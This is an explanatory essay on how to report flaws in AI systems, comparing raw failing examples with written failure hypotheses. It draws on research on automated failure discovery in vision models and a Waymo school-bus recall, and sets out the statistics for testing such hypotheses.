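# Reporting model flaws: written hypotheses or raw examples?

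## What a flaw report can contain

A flaw report is a message from someone who has found an AI system misbehaving to someone who can assess the problem or act on it. It can contain raw examples, a failure hypothesis, or both. A raw example is a record of the input, output and settings for one failure, with no claim about other inputs. A failure hypothesis is a one-sentence claim that the model fails more often than usual on a particular kind of input. People who test image recognition, hunt for security holes or study the insides of neural networks all write such reports, but they disagree about which of the two a good report needs.

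### Five photographs of a stop sign

In an invented example, a tester runs a car's object detector on street photographs and finds five in which it misses a stop sign. All five were taken at dusk with snow on the ground, and in each one a branch or a parked van hides part of the sign.

The tester could write that the detector misses stop signs in snow, and a developer who believed this would retrain it on winter photographs. If the tester instead wrote that it misses stop signs at dusk, the developer would adjust the camera's exposure settings or gather low-light images. If the tester wrote that it misses partly hidden stop signs, the developer would train it on obstructed signs or add software that remembers a sign seen clearly earlier. All three descriptions fit the five photographs, so a developer who picks the wrong one can finish a long repair without fixing the flaw.

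The five photographs are weak evidence of what causes the failures. Three conditions (snow, dusk and obstruction), each present or absent, make eight combinations, and all five photographs show the same one. Suppose for simplicity that the detector either always fails or always succeeds within each combination. The tester then knows the result for one combination, and there are 2⁷ = 128 possible sets of results for the other seven. In one of these, the detector fails only when snow, dusk and obstruction coincide. In another, it fails on every stop sign, whatever the conditions. Five hundred more photographs of half-hidden signs in snow at dusk would not reduce the number of possibilities, but one photograph of a half-hidden sign at noon in July would halve it. If the five photographs also share an unrecorded fourth property, such as having been taken by the same camera, the number rises to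 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Real detectors fail with some frequency rather than always or never, so in practice the tester needs many photographs of each combination.

Philosophers call this the underdetermination of theory by evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples, among other combinations. In mathematics, infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Each new point rules out infinitely many curves, but infinitely many still fit. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill worried about rival hypotheses that fit all the known facts but that nobody has thought of yet, which is the problem in the camera example.

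Most philosophers of science do not take this as a reason for general doubt. Philip Kitcher asks the doubter to produce an actual rival, so that people can consider whether it is serious. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin point out that two theories with identical consequences can still differ in how well other knowledge supports them. For the stop sign, Kitcher's demand is easy to meet, because the rival explanations involve ordinary conditions that tend to occur together in winter. Laudan and Leplin's point helps the developer, who may know that the training data held plenty of snow and almost no dusk, but an outside reporter usually lacks that knowledge and cannot get it from the five photographs. The five failures alone cannot separate the three hypotheses, but further testing can, because the hypotheses predict different results for photographs that nobody has taken yet.

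A practical way to tell whether two hypotheses really differ is to compare the repairs they call for. In its instructions for sorting an AI agent's mishaps, *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) places two incidents in one failure mode only if the same concrete mitigation would detect or prevent both. Advice such as "be more careful" does not count as a mitigation. Under this test, the five photographs might not belong together, which the tester may have overlooked. Poor light could account for three of the misses and the parked van for two.

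### Flaws, red teams and overseers

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source system for filing reports. Its broadest term is "flaw", which it defines as a set of conditions or behaviors that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. An incident is an event that has already led to harm, loss or a violation. Hazards and vulnerabilities are both conditions that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers tend to say "hazard" and security professionals "vulnerability".

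*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) defines a flaw more narrowly, as any unexpected model behavior outside the intent and scope that the model's makers have defined, where scope includes known limitations. Under this definition, a carmaker that had listed snow as a known limitation could argue that missing a stop sign in snow is not a flaw. That argument fails under the 2026 definition, because people expect a car to stop at stop signs whether or not the manual mentions it. The broader definition is better for comparing reports, because outsiders often find problems in areas where the developer never wrote a policy.

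Many raw examples come from red teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model fail. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that failures may carry over from one model to another and that several parties may be involved in fixing them, so one finding can matter to a developer, to the companies that build on its model and to a government agency. Here, "overseer" means anyone who must judge a model or act on its flaws: a developer, an auditor, the triage staff who sort incoming reports, a regulator, or a user deciding whether to trust an answer. When Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts, those who file reports wanted a simple process, while those who receive them wanted comprehensive detail.

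### From one transcript to a test that makes new cases

A reporter can send a single example, a one-sentence description of the flaw, or one of several things in between. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar range for evaluations in general. One extreme is a single score, which is easy to compare but can hide real differences between models. The other is a full list of the questions and the model's answers, which preserves everything but becomes impossible to read as the questions multiply, so in practice people show a handful of surprising outputs.

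For flaw reports the range looks roughly like this (the figures are invented):

| Format | In the stop-sign case | What the reporter is committed to |
|---|---|---|
| Single transcript | One photograph, the detector's output, the software version | This input failed once |
| Chosen set | The five photographs | These five failed and seem to belong together |
| Labeled cluster | Forty missed signs that an algorithm grouped, with the label "winter" | The forty resemble one another |
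| Sentence | "Misses stop signs at dusk" | Dusk photographs fail more often than others |
| Sentence with a measured failure rate | The same, plus "31 of 100 new dusk photographs, against 4 of 100 by day" | A figure that someone else can check |
| Test that generates cases | A program that darkens any street photograph and reruns the detector | Fresh photographs will fail too |

Researchers call the group in the third row a slice, which is a set of inputs, usually found by an algorithm, on which the model makes many errors. The label deserves some suspicion because it only describes what the forty photographs have in common. They may all show winter scenes even if winter caused none of the errors.

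One correctly detected sign at dusk does not refute the sentence in the fourth row. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) define a failure pattern as a description of inputs that a language model often gets wrong, and they stress that "often" does not mean "always." How often the model must fail to justify a warning depends on the setting. They suggest that an error in one case out of four might not be worth a warning in casual use but could be in medical diagnosis.

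Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) built a working version of the last row in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*. They studied CLIP, whose text encoder turns captions into lists of numbers that many image generators use. They searched for pairs of captions that CLIP encodes almost identically despite their different meanings, such as "a table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups." The language model GPT-4 read these pairs and wrote 14 general descriptions of the failures, including that models fail to distinguish quantifiers like "few" and "many." It then used the descriptions to produce over a thousand new failing pairs, which also served as a check on the descriptions.

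A single transcript, if honestly recorded, cannot be wrong, but it doesn't show how the detector will handle the next photograph. The reader will generalize from it anyway, but privately, where nobody can correct the guess. A sentence puts the guess in writing, so it can be false. Dusk photographs in which the detector finds the sign count against it, as do noon photographs in which the detector misses the sign in the same way. A sentence can also be true but nearly useless. Stringham and colleagues give the example of "complex problem solving", which might cover many of a model's errors along with many correct answers.

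### Patterns or proof

Tong and colleagues argue that evaluations should describe patterns of behavior "beyond giving examples" to be useful to a system's designer. Part of their reason is that a widely used model fails on more inputs than any team can read, and the designer has to decide what to fix first. Descriptions can also help produce examples on subjects the original data did not cover. When Tong and colleagues asked for failures relevant to self-driving cars, they got new caption pairs on that subject, written from general descriptions. Stringham and colleagues add that users cannot remember all of a model's errors if those errors scatter over many small types, whereas anyone can remember not to use a model for linear equations in one variable. These are good reasons to summarize the evidence, but they don't ensure that the summary is accurate.

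People in computer security, by contrast, tend to want proof first. A finding "has to be proven before it becomes useful," writes Stephen Sims of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, and a polished report with a severity rating is no evidence that the bug exists. This position has become more attractive because language models can produce plausible accounts of imaginary bugs with almost no effort. *Shepherding AI Reports*, a guide for people who handle bug reports for Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome, warns that reports written with AI are often nonsense, and that even in the sound ones the vital facts are hard to find in the prose. CyberScoop reports that GitHub, the code-hosting company, is tightening its definition of a complete report because so many arrive without a proof of concept, meaning a working demonstration. GitHub's *Raising the bar* tells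 newcomers to put work into one before they submit.

The two camps are closer than this suggests. OSVDB's *Proof of Concept* (2006), a post from a database of software vulnerabilities, recalls what the phrase first meant. A researcher would claim that a certain function in a certain program contained an exploitable overflow, then write code to support that general claim. A single example is also usually more informative in software than in a neural network. An engineer with a working exploit can usually trace it to a faulty line of code and see which other inputs would trigger it. An engineer with a photograph of a missed stop sign can trace the error only to millions of numerical weights, which don't reveal which other images the network would get wrong.

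Even "reproducible" needs a slightly different meaning for AI, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. OpenAI's safety bug bounty (2026) accepts certain attacks on its agents only if the behavior recurs at least 50% of the time, so a report that meets this requirement includes a claim about how often the behavior occurs.

### Four questions for any report

Whatever the format of a flaw report, an overseer can ask whether the reader understands the flaw, can act on it, and can predict which new cases will fail. The overseer can also ask whether the report is true of the system. For a written description, this last property is called faithfulness, and it is tested on cases that the writer did not use.

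A report can do well on some of these and badly on others, as a recent recall shows. In the autumn of 2025, driverless Waymo taxis repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Waymo explained this in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The cars stopped, or began to, then moved off before the bus had retracted its stop arm. According to Waymo, its software is designed to avoid blocking priority vehicles, and an August release had changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. Some cars wrongly calculated that they were in the way and drove on.

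This failure hypothesis is clear and names a cause, and Waymo could act on it. Its engineers identified the behavior in October, and by November 17 the company had updated all 3,067 vehicles. The hypothesis was less useful as a guide to new cases. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents in November after Waymo said it had made the updates. On January 12, 2026, another Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin. According to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the car sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No," and the car drove past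 the extended stop arms.

From outside, this looks like the failure in the recall. But a car that no longer avoids blocking a bus will still drive on if a person tells it that the bus is not loading, so by the same-mitigation test the January incident belongs to a different failure mode. The incident may be isolated. In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 of the vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and said that most of the incidents had happened after the repair. Waymo's account may be right about the early incidents but not apply to the later ones, or it may have been partly wrong from the start. The regulator says it will determine what caused the later incidents.

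## Writing a hypothesis from failing cases

Waymo's engineers could explain the school bus incidents because they knew how the software worked. An outside tester usually has to write a hypothesis from the failures without that knowledge. Since 2022, researchers who test image models have automated much of this work. Their methods mostly follow the same order: collect failures, group them, describe each group, sharpen the description, and generate new cases from it. The new cases are essential because it is easy to find a description that fits the old ones.

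### Flies on flowers

In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) tested ResNet-50, a standard image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. To avoid collecting new photographs, they used Imagen, a model that makes pictures from text.

They prompted Imagen with "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)" and ran the classifier on the results. The classifier failed on 0.48% of the pictures, not counting near misses, in which it chose a closely related label. They then pursued one error, the label "bee." The classifier gave that label to only 0.0014% of the pictures, so they needed about 1.4 million pictures to collect 20 examples.

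Next, their program grouped failures that shared a wrong label and had similar features according to another neural network. It used a captioning model, Flamingo, to describe the pictures in each group, then combined the sentences that best fitted the group as a whole. One caption described a fly in focus on a yellow flower, against a blurred green background.

This caption has the same problem as the five photographs of a stop sign, because any of the four details might explain the error. But Wiles and colleagues could order new pictures. Their program added each sentence on its own to the original prompt, measured the failure rate, and then tried dropping adjectives from the most promising one. What remained was "it is on a flower." With those words in the prompt, the failure rate rose to 4.11%, and the "bee" error became about 500 times as common. They did the same for two other animals:

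| Subject | Added sentence | All failures, before and after | Chosen error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly | "it is on a flower" | 0.48%, 4.11% | Bee: 0.0014%, 0.72% |
| Crayfish | "it is in a net" | 0.93%, 6.31% | Chain-link fence: 0.00047%, 1.73% |
| Persian cat | "the background is green" | 0.11%, 0.64% | Snow leopard: 0.00022%, 0.0032% |

Even so, about 96% of the pictures of flies on flowers did not count as failures, so the hypothesis describes a higher failure rate, not a failure that happens every time. Someone who tested it on ten generated pictures would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failures, and might wrongly dismiss it.

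The failure rates also depend on the source of the pictures. The classifier failed on 8% of ImageNet's own test photographs of flies, about twice its rate on Imagen's pictures of flies on flowers. Wiles and colleagues suggest that the generated pictures are more typical of their subject. The difference the flower makes is therefore more informative than either rate alone, and it also appeared with other sources. In sets of 30 pictures from DALL·E 2, another image generator, the number of flies labeled as bees rose from zero to nine when the prompt mentioned a flower. In sets of 30 from Google Images, it rose from zero to two, which would be weak evidence by itself.

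The program also missed a better hypothesis about Persian cats labeled as snow leopards. Its hypothesis was a green background. When the researchers wrote "it is walking in the snow" instead, the snow leopard error was five times as common as with the green background, and the overall failure rate reached 8.15%. The program could describe only the failures it had already collected, and Imagen presumably generates few images of Persian cats in snow unless prompted to.

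### What GPT-4 learned from 150 pairs

Wiles and colleagues knew the right label for every picture because they had chosen its subject. Tong and colleagues had no such labels for CLIP, since there is no correct list of numbers for a caption, but their pairs of captions let them find errors without labels. An image generator that relies on CLIP will draw nearly the same picture for both captions in a pair, and at least one picture will be wrong.

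Their system, MultiMon, compared every pair of sentences in a collection of captions. It used a second language model to identify pairs that differed in meaning, then kept the 150 of those that CLIP encoded most similarly. GPT-4 grouped these pairs and described the groups in one step. The choice of captions affected which of the 14 failures it named. Confusion between past, present and future appeared with only one of the two collections they tried, and confusion about numbers appeared only with the other.

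Tong and colleagues then tested image generators on 100 new pairs written from GPT-4's descriptions. Two of the researchers judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced each pair. At least one picture was wrong for 80.0% of the pairs, compared with 20.5% when they repeated the procedure starting from random pairs of captions. GPT-4 wrote plausible pairs in both cases, so the gap comes from the examples it was given.

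They also asked language models for descriptions without showing them any examples. The models named only 2 of the 14 failures, and new pairs written from their descriptions worked 29.3% of the time on average. A description can sound equally expert whether its author has studied 150 failures or none, so the recipient of a flaw report has good reason to ask for the examples as well.

### Sharpening a description with counterexamples

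A first description is often too broad or leaves out the detail that matters. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) wrote an algorithm, IntegrAI-Describe, to correct such descriptions. They wanted to teach people when to rely on an AI system, so the algorithm describes groups of inputs on which users should trust the system more, or less, than they do. The same steps would work on a group of failing cases.

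A language model reads captions of 15 random examples from the group and five from outside it, and describes what sets the group apart. The program then finds the example outside the group that best matches this description and the example inside the group that matches it worst. It adds both to the model's examples, and the model writes a new description. The program can repeat this for as many rounds as the user wants.

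In one case, the group contained highways at night with no cars. The first description was "The highway during the night with clear, rainy or snowy weather." It omitted the absence of cars because the captions mentioned cars only when they were present. The program then found a city street at night with many cars, which resembled the description but was outside the group. In response, the language model contrasted clear highways with busy city streets, and after one more round it described "a clear and uncongested highway during the night."

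Another test shows why the algorithm needs examples from outside the group. For a group of photographs that all contained apples, a version given only examples from inside the group produced the description "fruit," while the full version, with five rounds, produced "apple." Every picture in the group fits "fruit," so no example from inside it could show that the word is too broad. The average gain across many objects was small, though. On a 100-point measure of similarity to the right word, the version without outside examples scored 65.1, while the full version scored 67.0 before any extra rounds and 68.0 after ten. Each score had a margin of error of about three points.

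These counterexamples are also weaker than the ones a flaw report needs. The program checks whether a picture belongs to the group, but it doesn't run the AI system on new pictures that fit the description. Its description of the group can therefore be accurate but unrelated to why the system fails.

### Letting a person steer the search

In *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), a person words the hypothesis, using a tool called AdaVision. The user types a phrase such as "stop sign." AdaVision uses CLIP to find matching pictures in LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images, and runs the model under test on them. The user marks some of the results as passes, failures or off topic. The next search combines the phrase with the pictures the model failed on to find more like them, and the user can reword the phrase as a pattern emerges. After the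 user has explored one topic, GPT-3 suggests others, based partly on the topics that have produced many failures.

The tester in the stop-sign example could enter "stop sign at dusk," "stop sign in snow" and "stop sign behind a branch" in turn and compare the failures. Users in Gao and colleagues' study did something similar with Google's commercial object detector and found that it missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

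The study had 40 participants, all with some graduate-level training in machine learning or a related field. Each spent 15 to 20 minutes with the full tool and the same time with a simpler version that searched only for the typed phrase. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool and rated the work as easier. Twelve of the 40 found at least two bugs, meaning topics with a high failure rate, with the full tool, but only one did with the simpler version. Most participants did not find two bugs with either version, although they had little time and the models were strong.

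Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision's topics with captions from Domino, an automatic method that clusters a model's errors and describes each cluster. They gathered new pictures matching each description and tested a strong classifier on them. It failed on 28% of the pictures for AdaVision's topics and on 7% to 9% for Domino's, depending on the captioning method. The comparison somewhat favors AdaVision, because one of the researchers ran some of the sessions and the researchers kept each object's five topics with the most failures. But the gap is large, and AdaVision's topics also produced more failures than Domino's on a second classifier that the AdaVision users had never tested.

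### Starting with guesses

Some newer methods write hypotheses first and look for failures afterward. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, ask a language model what might make a task difficult. For detecting bicycles, it might suggest a bicycle at night or one lying on the ground. They add hypotheses based on patterns in captions of the test images. A vision-language model, which handles both pictures and text, then scores how well each object fits each hypothesis. The program keeps a hypothesis only if errors become more common as the fit gets stronger. It rejected the reasonable guess "very distant cars" because the errors followed no consistent trend. The data contained too few cars mostly hidden by trees to accept or reject that hypothesis.

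Zhang and colleagues had experts define a set of error slices, then measured what fraction of the ten best matches for each slice belonged to it. Hypotheses from the language model's general knowledge scored 0.62, those from patterns in the data scored 0.21, and the two together scored 0.73. In MultiMon's test, by contrast, language models could name only 2 of 14 failures without examples. The results probably differ because general knowledge is a good source of hypotheses about ordinary difficulties but a poor one for a model's peculiar flaws. It is easy to guess that dark or hidden objects are hard to detect, but few people would guess that CLIP confuses "few" with "many." The 0.62 may also be high because the experts thought of the same familiar difficulties as the language model.

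Full sentences did better than combinations of tags. An earlier method, HiBug2, tags each object with attributes and searches for combinations that go with errors. It produced 3,666 slices on this benchmark, and a language model judged 36% of them relevant to the experts' slices. Zhang and colleagues' method produced 102 sentences, 74% of them relevant, which covered more of the experts' list. Tags can record that an object is a dumpster or is hidden, but they cannot easily express that a dumpster looks like a truck.

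Another recent approach is to train a model to find the failures. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL*, trained one model to write questions about pictures that another model would answer wrongly. Training raised the share of its valid questions that were answered wrongly from 32.20% to 47.58%. When the researchers stopped rewarding variety, the share rose to 66.70%, but the model kept reusing a few templates such as "How many..." and covered fewer skills. Someone who reports hundreds of failures may likewise have found only one flaw.

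Developers have begun to use such searches while building models. In *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026), a stronger model searches for a small model's weaknesses and catalogs them. Each entry is a cluster of failures with a severity score and the questions that trigger them, so a developer can read the summary and rerun the cases. Some entries in such a catalog might apply to other models. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 sorted the errors of several models into failure modes. When two models got the same question wrong, it gave both errors the same label 71% to 76% of the time. With only about a dozen labels, some of that agreement would occur by chance.

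### Mixed groups and vague wording

If a group contains some stop signs missed because of poor light and others missed because of a parked van, a captioning model will describe whatever the pictures share, which may just be the street. Wiles and colleagues acknowledge that bad grouping can lead to descriptions that don't raise the failure rate. They test every description on new pictures, so bad grouping makes them miss a flaw rather than report a false one. Someone who reports a caption without this test may describe a flaw that doesn't exist.

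Gao and colleagues read Domino's captions and found that 61.6% from one captioning method and 33.3% from another were nonsensical or did not refer to the object in question. One read "a photo of skiing at sandal." They suspect that a strong classifier's few remaining errors may have little in common. A sensible caption can also mislead. "A woman sitting on a chair holding a broom" describes a coherent group of pictures, but the classifier failed on only 10% of new pictures that matched it, so the woman and the chair probably had little to do with the errors.

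Wording can also be too general to guide a repair. Jain and colleagues sort their questions by the skill needed to answer them, into categories such as "traffic sign recognition." The largest model they tested failed on 40.7% of the questions in that category. This might persuade a developer to work on signs, but the developer still wouldn't know whether snow, dusk or obstruction caused the failures. More precise descriptions can be too numerous for any team to read without grouping them again. *FailureAtlas* (2025) searched automatically for the smallest combinations of concepts that make image generators fail, such as "wooden table," and found 247,430 error slices for one generator and 439,942 for another.

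### When the important thing is missing

The empty highway was hard to describe because its defining feature was an absence. *Absence is Presence* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this difficulty partly to training text, which mostly describes what is there. A picture also lacks countless things, and a useful caption has to pick out the one that matters, such as a missing manhole cover. The paper's system builds an internal representation of a safe version of the scene, then describes how the real scene differs.

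A correct description of an absence can still be hard to use, because the software that searches for matching pictures may ignore the word "no." Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that such models often did no better than chance on negated descriptions. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, report that CLIP could do much worse than the 25% expected from guessing among four captions. It chose the right caption 69.1% of the time when that caption described something present, but 6.8% of the time when it only said what was absent. When they searched for pictures without a giraffe, the top four results all contained one. AdaVision also searches with CLIP, so a user who typed "stop sign with no snow" would probably get many pictures with snow.

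Pokhrel and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the description. For "a kitchen with no toaster," their method looks for kitchens and separately lowers the score of any picture that seems to contain a toaster. With one version of CLIP, this raised accuracy on the same kind of test from 24.8% to 82.4%. The method works best for missing objects. It is less suited to "a skier not looking at the camera," because detecting a skier doesn't show where the skier is looking.

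*LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024) avoids negation by describing the images a model classifies correctly. One of its test cases is a classifier that looks for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition with a chest tube, so a classifier can learn to rely on the tube and miss more of the patients who don't have one. Captions of the missed cases would be unlikely to mention the missing tube. *LADDER* instead computes how the correctly classified images differ on average from the misclassified ones, and retrieves the 100 sentences from radiology reports that best match the difference. Many mention chest tubes. A language model reads the sentences and proposes that the classifier depends on the tubes, and the program then checks whether errors are more common in images that seem to lack them.

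A person can make the same comparison by eye, but needs some cases that the model got right. The tester with five photographs of missed stop signs would need to add photographs of signs that the detector found.

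## Testing whether the hypothesis is true

Suppose the tester with the five photographs settles on the hypothesis that the detector misses stop signs at dusk. Testing this requires new photographs, a count of the failures, and something to compare the count with.

### One more example

The quickest check, running the detector on one new photograph of a stop sign at dusk, provides little evidence. Suppose the hypothesis is true, and the detector misses 60% of stop signs at dusk but only 28% of all stop signs. It will still find the sign in four out of ten dusk photographs. If dusk makes no difference, it will miss the sign 28% of the time. A miss is therefore only about twice as likely if the hypothesis is true (60 ÷ 28 ≈ 2.1), which shouldn't persuade anyone with serious doubts.

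A hypothesis is also harder to test because a language model can answer the same prompt correctly once and wrongly the next time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants. Under the strictest score, a model passes a family only if it gets all four variants right across repeated attempts (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

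The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their strict scores averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. Someone who tried one prompt once would almost always have seen a correct answer, even though these models were unreliable on about one family in seven.

A single failure can also be misleading. Each family grew from a prompt that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once in four tries, yet the best models usually answer these prompts correctly. Some of the original failures may have been chance errors, and others may have been peculiar to one weaker model.

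How a tester sets up the prompt also affects the result. *Measured or Real?* (2026) put 2,365 school science questions to several language models under 32 configurations that varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. It measured how reliably a single configuration shows which questions are hard for a model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was no higher than 0.65 for any model. Averaging over all 32 configurations raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance.

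A tester who studies a language model should therefore vary the prompts and repeat each one. Repeats don't replace new prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together. Forty prompts run four times each provide 40 independent cases, not 160. Rojas reports that *Humanity's First Exam* allows for this kind of dependence by resampling whole families when it calculates its margins of error.

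### From a sentence to a performance gap

For *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) had to check 180 hypotheses that people had written about an object detector. Their procedure would also work for the stop signs.

The tester first defines the terms in the hypothesis. "Dusk" might mean the half hour after sunset or any scene with a dim sky. A tester who decides this after seeing the results can easily count a missed sign as dusk and a detected one as late afternoon. Johnson and colleagues wrote a labeling guide that defined a match. The tester should also decide in advance what counts as a miss and how large a difference would matter.

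The tester next needs to collect new photographs that fit the hypothesis. The original five can't be used because the tester chose them for being failures. Johnson and colleagues edited each hypothesis into a short caption and used CLIP to rank images by their similarity to it. They then checked the top-ranked images by eye and kept the first 40 that matched, or fewer if they found fewer. For comparison, they used the 100 images that CLIP ranked closest to a plain caption naming the object. These may be unusually clear views of the object, which would make the gaps look larger, so a random sample of the class would be safer if the tester can get one.

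The tester runs the detector on both sets and calculates the performance gap. If D is the set of all stop-sign photographs and G is the set of those that fit the hypothesis, then:

performance gap = (right answers in D ÷ photographs in D) − (right answers in G ÷ photographs in G)

Johnson and colleagues count a hypothesis as correct if accuracy on the group is lower than accuracy on the class by more than a threshold, τ. With τ = 0.2, the gap has to be more than 20 percentage points. Without a threshold, half of all arbitrary descriptions would pass, since accuracy on almost any group is slightly above or below average.

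Suppose the detector finds the sign in 72 of 100 photographs from the class and in 16 of 40 dusk photographs. The gap is 0.72 − 0.40 = 0.32. Because both figures come from samples, the tester also needs a margin of error. The standard error of the difference is √(0.72 × 0.28 ÷ 100 + 0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 40), or about 0.09. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95% interval of about 0.14 to 0.50.

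Zero is outside this interval, so the tester can conclude that the detector does worse at dusk. The estimated gap of 0.32 is above the threshold of 0.20, but the interval includes 0.20, so the tester cannot yet conclude that the true gap is above the threshold. Showing that would take about 140 dusk photographs instead of 40, if the success rates stayed the same.

The tester then looks for counterexamples, starting with the 16 dusk photographs in which the detector found the sign. If most of those signs stand under a streetlight, a better hypothesis might be that the detector misses unlit stop signs at dusk. If it also misses faded signs at noon, the underlying problem may be low contrast. Either revision is a new hypothesis fitted to these photographs, so the tester needs to check it on another fresh set.

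A hypothesis can pass every step and still be wrong about the cause. If most of the dusk photographs came from one car with a dirty camera lens, the gap would be real, but the dirty lens might be causing all of it. To rule this out, the tester could photograph the same signs with the same camera at noon and at dusk.

### How many of the errors it explains

Even a true hypothesis may describe only a small part of the problem. Stringham and colleagues define two measures that help a reader judge its importance:

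coverage = wrong answers in G ÷ wrong answers in D

error ratio = wrong answers in G ÷ right answers in G

To calculate coverage, the tester has to find every error that fits the hypothesis, so a convenient sample of 40 is no longer enough. Suppose the full collection holds 1,000 photographs of stop signs, and the detector misses the sign in 280 of them. Sixty of the photographs show dusk, and the detector misses the sign in 36 of these and finds it in 24. Coverage is 36 ÷ 280, or 12.9%, and the error ratio is 36 ÷ 24, or 1.5. Fixing all 36 dusk errors would raise the detector's accuracy on stop signs from 72% to 75.6%.

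The table compares this hypothesis with a broader one and a narrower one, using invented figures for the same collection:

| The detector misses stop signs... | Photographs | Missed | Performance gap | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outdoors | 980 | 275 | 0.00 | 98.2% | 0.39 |
| at dusk | 60 | 36 | 0.32 | 12.9% | 1.5 |
| behind parked vans in snow at dusk | 4 | 4 | 0.72 | 1.4% | undefined |

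"Outdoors" covers nearly all the errors because nearly all stop signs are outdoors, so it gives the developer nothing to work on. The narrowest hypothesis describes a condition in which the detector always failed, but it rests on four photographs. Its error ratio is undefined because the detector was never right. Stringham and colleagues had the same difficulty with a category of school math problems that a model always got wrong, and they left that category out of their analysis to avoid skewing it.

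They treat an error ratio of at least 0.5, or at least one wrong answer in three, as high enough to warn users about. This cutoff can be uninformative for a model that is weak everywhere. In the math section of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, every subject met the cutoff for the older language model GPT-3.5-turbo, so the subjects together covered 100% of the errors. A user could learn that the model was bad at math, but not which kind of math to avoid. The performance gap helps because it compares each group with the rest of the model's work.

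Coverage can be low even when the tester has found every group that passes. Stringham and colleagues also sorted 4,900 school math problems by the 49 curriculum standards they belonged to. Five standards passed the cutoff for GPT-3.5-turbo and accounted for 37.6% of its errors. Only one passed for the stronger GPT-4o, and it accounted for 11.2% of that model's errors. A correct report naming that standard would leave almost nine-tenths of GPT-4o's errors unexplained.

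### Using a second model as the checker

Language models can propose hypotheses faster than people can test them by hand. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) used one model, the proposer, to suggest how two sets of text differ, and another, the verifier, to test each suggestion on more text than the proposer saw. For a flaw report, the two sets could be prompts that a model answered wrongly and prompts that it answered correctly. The same method can describe what activates a unit inside a neural network.

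The proposer, GPT-3, reads five texts from each set and completes a sentence about how the second group differs from the first. The program repeats this with other samples until it has 60 hypotheses. The verifier receives one text from each set and judges whether the first fits a hypothesis better than the second. It then judges the pair in the opposite order, which cancels out any bias toward answering yes. After the verifier has judged 400 random pairs, the program ranks the hypotheses and keeps the best five.

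Zhong and colleagues tested this on 54 pairs of text sets for which people had already described the difference. Without a verifier, a smaller version of GPT-3 produced a description close to the human one for 4 of the 54 pairs. With a verifier, the same proposer did so for 17. A larger proposer that the researchers had trained for the task did so for 41, or 76%.

The 2022 system still lacked a separate set of texts for the final test. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) added one in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*. They split each collection in half and let the system use only the first half, then had people check a selection of its hypotheses on the second. They measured a hypothesis's validity as the share of texts that fit it in one of the two sets being compared, minus the share in the other. On the first half, a language model called the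 validator estimated this difference, and the program discarded any hypothesis with a p-value above 0.001. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.

With GPT-4 as the proposer, the validator raised the success rate on artificial problems with known answers from 8% to 27%, but the system still got most of them wrong.

One test compared the inputs that only the first of two language models answered correctly with those that only the second did. The system reported that one group more often had an informal tone. The validator estimated the difference at 0.24, while human raters working on the second half of the data estimated it at 0.08. The validator's figure was higher than the human one for all five discoveries that Zhong and colleagues discuss in detail. This was partly expected because the program had selected hypotheses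 that scored well on the first half. Across the discoveries that people checked, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.71, so the validator was better at ranking hypotheses than at estimating the size of the differences.

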